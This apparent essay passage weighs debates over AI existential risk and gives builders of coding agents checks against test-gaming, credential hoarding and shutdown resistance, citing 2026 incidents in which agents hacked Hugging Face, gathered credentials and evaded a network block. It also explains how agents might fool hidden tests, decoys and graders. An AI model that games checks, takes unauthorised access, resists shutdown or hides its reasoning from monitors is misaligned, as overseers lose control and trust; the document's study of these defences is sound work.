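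Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had gaps too large to justify the roughly 50% chance of disaster Yudkowsky gave at the time. Garfinkel calls the examples in his own post cherry-picked and gives about a 50% chance that he will want to correct something in it. He adds that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him, and that Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising an AI project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits of percent, which he described as still extremely high.

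In his later reflections, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly supported his main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Some readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, and he replied that few people of that age start an organisation to prevent the disaster they predict.

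Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that anyone who says something new about a hard subject will have a mixed record, whereas people who never make big claims can't get them wrong. He thinks that deferring to someone is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky has been unusually good at finding those ideas. Readers can allow for his overconfidence and still learn from his view of the problem.

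Ngo illustrated this with a hypothetical organisation dedicated to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Its value, he argued, would depend mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and Ngo gives them 10%. Someone who simply switched from Ngo's view to Yudkowsky's would value the organisation nine times as much. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, give it 30% of the weight, and give his own figure the rest:

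0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about twice Ngo's own 10%, a difference he considers small when so much else about a grant is uncertain.

Another commenter objected that the exact probability can matter enormously. Preventing a deadly pandemic saves the long-term future only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. A 50% chance that AI will do so halves the long-term value of work on pandemics, while a 99.99% chance leaves only one ten-thousandth of that value. A funder choosing between the two dangers therefore needs a good estimate, and a forecaster's record is relevant to how much to trust the forecaster's estimate.

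Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim only experts can judge today may become easy for anyone to check later. In his example, only experts can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Nobody would be around to check a prediction of extinction, so only nearer forecasts can be used. Yudkowsky's mistakes in those are a good reason to distrust his dates and his near-certainty, but they have no bearing on whether a goal-directed machine would have a reason to keep running.

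### Claims that nothing could refute

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that AI trained by anything like today's methods will have alien goals and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed it harshly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

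Part of their complaint is about presentation, though their more important objections are to the thesis itself. The chapter with the main argument includes about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words of stories about an imaginary company, but cites almost no research. A reader could agree that the parables are tiresome and still accept the thesis.

Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about training should predict something about the models we already have. They don't demand evidence from a superintelligent machine, which would be unreasonable. Millions of people use today's models every day, and hardly anyone catches one plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to seem friendly and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same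 could be said of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

The cookie example is persuasive because we already know a lot about colleagues, including that very few of them are poisoners. People disagree about how common bad motives are in a new kind of machine. But Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for consistency. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour, such as blackmail in Anthropic's tests, as evidence for their theory, so they must also count its absence as evidence against it. Suppose such behaviour has a 90% chance of turning up if training produces alien goals and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Finding it then multiplies the odds on their theory by 1.5. Not finding it would have cut the odds to a quarter of what they were, since 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

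Barnett and colleagues also argue that blackmail, flattery and cheating are human failings, so these behaviours support a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. But their theory has a similar weakness. Humans include both the colleague with the cookies and Hitler, whom they mention themselves, so it is hard to think of behaviour that the theory would rule out. One reader who replied to the essay called the alien part a red herring, because a single human becoming superintelligent could also end in disaster, since that person would want things that the rest of us don't. The reader wished that the essay had strengthened the argument before attacking it.

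The book compares training to evolution, which gave people tastes nobody could have predicted, such as the one for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, who will very likely consider lending at interest immoral if everyone in their culture does. This difference is a real weakness in the comparison with evolution, but the coin-collecting agent learned the wrong goal even though training adjusted its connections directly.

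Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will have only one try, because they can't correct a machine already strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues see a long range of power between helpless and unstoppable, with companies such as Microsoft somewhere in the middle, and expect people to find and fix problems along the way. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after their essay, supports both sides to some extent. The agents were strong enough to break into another company's systems but not to prevent OpenAI from stopping them, which places them within that range. The attack also grew out of reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues had listed among the more plausible risks. But the fix came after the damage, and finding and fixing problems gets harder if later systems learn to hide their failures.

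Other replies to the essay defended the use of theory. If the argument is that a machine would have reason to deceive people only once it is good at deception, then honest behaviour by weaker machines doesn't refute it. MIRI had made a similar point in its answer to Cegłowski. Sandcastle builders can test any idea, but aeroplane designers have to rely more on theory because a test may kill the pilot, and people who study extinction have to rely on it most. This is a fair reason to accept some untested reasoning, but it does little to justify near certainty about the conclusion, since long chains of such reasoning often go wrong.

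In its answer, MIRI also listed five beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Two of them are that a machine's improvements to itself could double its abilities in closer to weeks than years, and that a problem-solver without empathy is easier to build than one with it. Researchers can look for evidence on both. Language models are already some evidence against the second, because they learned to write sympathetically as soon as they learned to write well. MIRI would probably answer that writing sympathetically isn't the same as caring, and then the dispute depends on how to measure what a model cares about. Experiments like Højmark and colleagues' have started to measure this for one motive.

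### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Advocates sometimes make a personal argument in return, that sceptics haven't read the literature. Field (2025) collected some evidence on this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) answered. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements.

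The least worried people tended to know the terms least well. One term was *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But the survey would show the same result if people who were already worried went on to read about safety and learned its terms. The result also depends partly on about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that paid for the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the academics and engineers. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23, so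 familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

The paper's summary also understates the experts' knowledge by saying that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it. The other 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, so many of them may have recognised the term too. Experts who didn't know the name may still have known the idea, since about half of all respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

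Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to separating the two explanations. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts to read: Russell on alignment, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards people were slightly more worried on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

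Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of a book's effect. But FRI's sceptics had hardly changed their views after eight weeks, and by then they were presumably familiar with the arguments.

A text's author may still affect whether people read it. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers about the risks. Field reports that machine learning researchers preferred material by other machine learning researchers that was more technical and less philosophical. Field had Claude extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews and based his nine statements on them.

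### The same arguments from other people

Readers who can't stand Yudkowsky or the movement around him can find most of the main arguments in other writers' work. Few of these writers are completely unconnected to him or the movement, so the table includes the most important connections and limits.

| Argument | Where else to read it | Connection or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is good doesn't make an agent want it | David Hume on belief and desire | Wrote in the eighteenth century about people; many philosophers disagree with him |
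| A machine may carry out the purpose we gave it instead of the one we meant | Wiener's 1960 article on automation | Wrote long before MIRI existed; doesn't argue that machines would seek power |
| A planner that wants reward would try to control its source | Cohen, Hutter and Osborne | Hutter's former student Leike wrote a paper with MIRI researchers; the argument needs strong assumptions |
| Training can instil the wrong goal by accident | Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment | A result that others can repeat, but with a very simple agent |
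| Power helps with almost any goal | Tarsney for the proofs, Thorstad for the objections | Thorstad sets out the argument in order to criticise it |
| A machine accepts correction only under certain conditions | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues on the off-switch game | Comes from the group of Russell, whom MIRI listed as an adviser in 2015 |
| More autonomy for agents leaves people with less control | Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues | Doubt that today's agents have goals of their own; mention instrumental convergence only in passing |

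## What should someone who builds agents do with the arguments?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, builds the kind of AI the arguments are about and takes the risk seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also criticises people who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and thinks some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024. Other builders can likewise judge the arguments separately from their advocates, by checking whether a particular agent meets the premises of each argument.

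Suppose a company gives a coding agent three days to move its billing software to a new database. The agent can change the company's code repository, has credentials for its cloud account, and can start other agents to help. The company judges the work by whether its automated tests pass.

### Checking the coding agent

The Goodhart argument applies if the agent can score well on a proxy without doing what people want. The coding agent can do this because the proxy for working software is passing tests, and it can edit the tests. The company therefore has to check whether the agent can change anything the company uses to judge it. Locking the test files helps, but the agent could still write code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers.

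To measure the gap, the company can keep a second set of tests that the agent never sees. Suppose the new software passes 98% of the visible tests and 90% of the hidden ones. Some difference is normal, because code often fails on cases nobody thought of. The company learns more by giving the agent extra time or attempts. If the visible score then rises to 99% and the hidden score falls to 80%, the extra effort is raising the visible score but making the software worse.

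*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, sets out the machine learning agenda that MIRI pursued alongside agent foundations, and it proposes a related test. It suggests building game environments with glitches that only a clever player could exploit, and looking for designs that score well without using them. The company could plant a similar flaw in a practice repository, or set an impossible task and see whether the agent admits that it can't do it. But if the agent never exploits the flaw in 200 runs, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 cases in 10,000 real jobs. Even that limit assumes that the agent behaves the same way at work as it does in tests.

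Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will gather access beyond its task if the access might help and nothing else it cares about holds it back. A credential that opens the whole cloud account would help the coding agent with almost any obstacle, so the first condition holds. The second depends on how training shaped the agent, which nobody can tell from its design. But the company can limit the agent to the access its job needs and decide who approves more. It can start by comparing the permissions it granted with the ones the agent used. If the agent used 4 out of 30, the company can withdraw most of the rest.

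Decoys can help explain any excess. Suppose the company leaves two unused credentials, one that would get the agent past an obstacle in its task and one that opens only the marketing department's files. An over-eager agent may use the first, but it has no reason to copy the second. An agent that copies both is acting more like the agents did in July, when they collected credentials in case somebody needed them later.

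The arguments about shutdown apply only if the agent knows people may stop it, can affect whether they do, and prefers finishing strongly enough to act on that preference. The coding agent could read about the stop procedure in the repository and could start a copy of its work on another machine. Only experiments can show what it prefers. The company can interrupt it at random moments, including just before it finishes, and vary the wording of the request, since wording made such a difference in the shutdown tests. In half the runs, the company can also announce in the morning that it will stop the agent at five o'clock. If the agents that received the announcement start more background jobs before five than the others, the announcement is the likely cause.

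A builder also needs to know whether stopping the agent depends on its cooperation. OpenAI has built a system called Control Room to remove that dependence. Control Room cuts off a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research job having its own way to shut down. An abrupt stop during the billing software's migration could leave half the customers' records in the old database and half in the new one. The company would have to divide the migration into steps it can undo, which would take longer.

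The last check is on the agents that the coding agent starts. Soares and colleagues showed that an agent can accept shutdown itself and still have no reason to build obedient helpers. A coding agent can cause the same failure without a motive, because it writes its helpers' instructions and may leave a rule out by accident. Suppose it is told not to touch live customer records, and each handover preserves the rule 95% of the time. A helper three levels down then has an 86% chance of receiving the rule, and one ten levels down has a 60% chance.

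So the company should ask whether its limits exist only as text or the platform enforces them. A platform can refuse to give a helper any permission its parent lacks, make all the agents share one budget, and send a stop command to every descendant. An easy check is to stop the first agent and count how many agents are still running a minute later.

Taylor and colleagues consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing some fact that it could discover. Decoys and hidden tests fail this standard because they stop working once the agent learns to recognise them. Withholding a permission from the agent meets it. The company should therefore use decoys to measure the agent's behaviour and rely on something else to contain it.

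### Bounded tasks and mild optimisation

These checks leave the agent's design unchanged. The theory also includes ideas for designing agents that are less dangerous when their goals are slightly wrong, though all of them make the agent less useful.

The simplest precaution is to give an agent a task with an end, such as "Move the database by Friday, then stop", rather than "keep improving the billing system". This limits the goal but not the effort the agent puts into it. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a system that has to make only 1,000 paperclips uses every resource it can get to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors weren't faulty. A coding agent told to move the database could likewise rent more and more machines to raise its confidence that the move succeeded from 99% to 99.9%.

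Bostrom suggested building an agent that settles for a good enough plan. Taylor and colleagues reply that this works only if the agent happens to think of a modest plan first. An agent told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty might first consider making as many as physically possible, find that this plan qualifies, and carry it out.

Another approach penalises the agent for its effects on the world, but it is hard to separate the effects people want from the ones they don't. A machine told to build someone a house while keeping its impact low could get a better score by building the house and then stopping the owner from moving in. A penalty on every record changed in a billing system would discourage the migration itself.

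Spending caps and credentials that expire on Friday night avoid some of these puzzles because they don't depend on how the agent understands its goal. But they can stop the agent before it finishes. If the migration needs four days, someone has to look at what the agent has done and decide whether to give it another day.

*Mild optimisation* is the attempt to build a system that optimises only as much as its task requires. The best-defined version is Jessica Taylor's 2015 proposal, the *quantilizer*, which works in three steps.

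1. Choose a base distribution, a way of picking actions at random that is reasonably safe. For the coding agent, this might be the changes that the company's own engineers would plausibly write.
2. Rank the possible actions by how well they are likely to achieve the goal.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely changes to the code, and one of them looks perfect because it disables the tests. The scores of the other 9,999 follow a bell curve. The table shows the chance that the agent picks the bad change, and the average score of the other changes it chooses from, in standard deviations above the mean.

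| How the agent picks | Chance of the bad change | Average score of honest options |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top scorer | 100% | none picked |
| At random from the top 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| At random from all of them | 0.01% | 0 |

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the same limit applies to the average harm:

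expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / q

The limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, and Taylor's justification for the design starts from this ignorance. If the base actions do fairly little harm on average, but that hidden harm is otherwise distributed among them in the worst possible way, quantilizing is the best available strategy.

Builders can get a similar guarantee without ranking every possible change. If they draw ten changes from the base distribution and keep the best, a change that comes up once in 10,000 draws will appear in at most about one in 1,000 batches of ten. With 10,000 draws per batch, that upper limit reaches 100%, so the guarantee is worthless. Drawing more changes therefore weakens the guarantee, and a team that does so to get better code may not realise this.

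An agent that works for days has a harder problem, because small risks add up. If it makes 300 separate choices, each with a 1% chance of a bad change, it has a 95% chance of making at least one. It could choose at random among whole three-day plans instead, but then the base distribution has to contain enough plans that succeed. Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem with quantilizers. The base has to be safe to pick from at random, and its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. The work of past engineers might satisfy both conditions for a routine migration, but it's unclear what would for a task no engineer has done before.

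### Systems without goals of their own

Yoshua Bengio proposes a bigger change, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without trying to make anything happen (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by estimating probabilities based on those theories. The system keeps track of its uncertainty and doesn't settle on a single theory when several fit.

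The billing company couldn't hand the migration to such a system, but could use it to check the coding agent. Suppose the agent wants to delete a storage folder, and the checker estimates a 3% chance that the folder holds the only copy of some customer records. If the company's limit is 1%, the platform blocks the deletion until someone has reviewed it. The amount of unnecessary review depends on how often the checker blocks harmless actions. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the checker needlessly blocks 1% of them, someone has to review 20 harmless actions every day.

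The checker's estimates would also become a proxy. An agent that tries many versions of a plan until one gets through is searching for the checker's mistakes, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. Bengio's design removes goals from the checker, which is valuable, but the company still has an agent with a goal, and the design leaves open how to build that agent.

People may also turn the checker into an agent. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects competition to undo designs of this kind: "It is not an agent? We can and will make it an agent." A short program could ask a predictor which action would most probably complete the migration, then carry out that action. The design could still work, but a technical proposal also needs rules about deployment and someone to enforce them.

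### What developers have adopted

Two of the leading companies now have written policies on some of the same questions. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, came out in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down. A model may object or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage its work or escape to get its way. This means a model won't resist in those ways even when doing so would be right. Anthropic prefers this to relying on values that nobody can yet verify. The constitution also covers chains of agents. If one agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, the next should treat it only as a report that somebody approved.

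This is close to asking a model to be corrigible, but it lacks the guarantee the theorists were looking for. Anthropic relies on training and explanation. Khursheed and colleagues' small models had also been trained on a written constitution, but they still learned to cheat when cheating was rewarded.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines *safety cases* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be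 difficult.

Much of OpenAI's guidance on training is concrete. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists recommendations to stop rewarding models for exploiting their tests, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to a coding agent once it is working in a customer's repository.

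By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

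Both companies also paused some of their work during the year. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's first pause, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement of its second. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

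| When | Company | What it stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities |
| Late summer | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning, temporarily | Agents in test environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet |
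| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training had got past a network block |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

Anthropic's delay was still running at the start of December. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with security by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Under another new rule, which Anthropic calls experimental, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier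 before using it in research to improve later models (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). As of its November account, OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic has also begun to act on its promise of outside evaluators. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outsiders the kind of access employees have. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without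 revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get much less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. CNA also reports concern about independence, since the companies choose their own reviewers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* mentions that OpenAI has promised a similar approach, but a promise is weaker evidence than access already granted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five principles to include in legislation, among them embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

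The companies' own explanations for these measures don't support crediting agent foundations, even though many of the measures match its concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August changes to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. Amodei's September essay cites the same incident and the growing role of AI in building AI, and compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A security engineer could have recommended most of the new controls without knowing about instrumental convergence.

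### Is the theory any use to builders?

Builders often object that people learn about safety by working with real systems. Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow AI down in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment was like trying to understand human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models.

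Much of the recent record supports him. Researchers found by experiment that clearer instructions stopped some models from resisting shutdown, and OpenAI had no theorem predicting that its agents would set up a message board. Soares and Fallenstein's favourite example of theory coming first was chess. Bridges and aircraft support their case less, because engineers who knew the basic physics still had to build and test a great deal.

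But Soares and colleagues described the shutdown problem in 2015, about a decade before anyone had a language model worth testing for it. Developers can also learn from experience only while their mistakes are small enough to survive. Amodei argues that agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He concludes that developers should slow down now to have time to learn from models that aren't yet that dangerous. So he and the theorists disagree mostly about when studying the problem becomes productive.

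A second complaint is that the theory has produced few usable methods. Taylor and colleagues come close to conceding this about the methods of their time. They review three ways of letting people switch an agent's goal without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent the switch, and find that all three "leave much to be desired". Later work has given builders methods to try, such as the training that made language models less willing to give something up to influence their own shutdown, though they still sometimes did.

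Part of the explanation is that Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that would hold for systems far more capable than any in existence, so they reject solutions that work today but would predictably fail later. That standard makes sense for a research agenda, but a company using an agent to move a database can reasonably accept a solution they would reject, provided it checks the solution again when it installs a stronger model.

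Theory and practice were never sharply separate, either. In 2016 Amodei, Paul Christiano and other machine learning researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", about practical safety problems in modern systems. Taylor and colleagues report a fair amount of overlap with it, and say that conversations with Christiano inspired some of their topics. The two groups exchanged ideas, so it is hard to say which deserves credit for a method both discussed.

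MIRI gave up the programme it founded, so a builder may wonder why they should take it up. Soares and Yudkowsky thought the work was too slow, but they still considered the problems real. Their decision is a good reason for a company not to wait for a general theory of agents before securing its cloud account, but it doesn't affect whether the company's coding agent can edit its own tests.

The theory is more useful to builders as a warning than as a method, because so far it has few methods that work on the agents they are building. A useful warning draws attention to a problem that builders might have missed, so the theory deserves little credit for the advice to limit an agent's permissions, which security engineers have given for decades.

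The theory adds more where the safeguard and the agent affect each other. For example, OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it. If graders punished every written plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down its plans, and the reasoning would then be useless to the people monitoring it. The recommendation applies Goodhart's law to oversight, whether or not OpenAI got the idea from the theory. Ordinary security practice wouldn't suggest it, because a firewall isn't trained on the alarms it sets off.

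Critics of the companies think that warnings and careful engineering won't be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that well-run operations and moderate caution will do the same for superintelligence. He complains that Amodei asserts that they will without arguing for it. Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has tried those choices on a superintelligence, but thezvi's doubt rests on theory too. For a builder, the disagreement affects how much to trust a safeguard after the next upgrade, and repeating the tests is far easier than settling the argument.

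### What builders can give back

Builders have evidence that theorists lack, including evidence against the theory. Suppose the billing company interrupts its agent in 1,000 runs, half of them within minutes of finishing, and finds that the agent never resists or prepares to resist. That would count against a strong general drive to finish, at least for this model on this kind of task. Companies seldom publish such results because nothing happened, but the results would provide evidence that public lists of incidents lack.

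A useful report would include the model version, its exact instructions, the permissions it had, which of them it used, and how many comparable runs went well. It would also record whether the behaviour stopped when someone stated the priorities more clearly.

The most valuable cases are those in which an assumption fails. Standard models describe a single agent that protects its own ability to act, so they don't fit the July agents that gave up their own runs to help others. Thornley's proposal assumes that tampering with a shutdown button usually requires the agent to give something up. A company that runs coding agents can test this on its own systems by measuring how much time and money an agent needs to start a copy of itself on another machine. If it needs only two seconds and a fraction of a cent, an agent with the preferences Thornley recommends would have almost nothing to lose by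 doing it.
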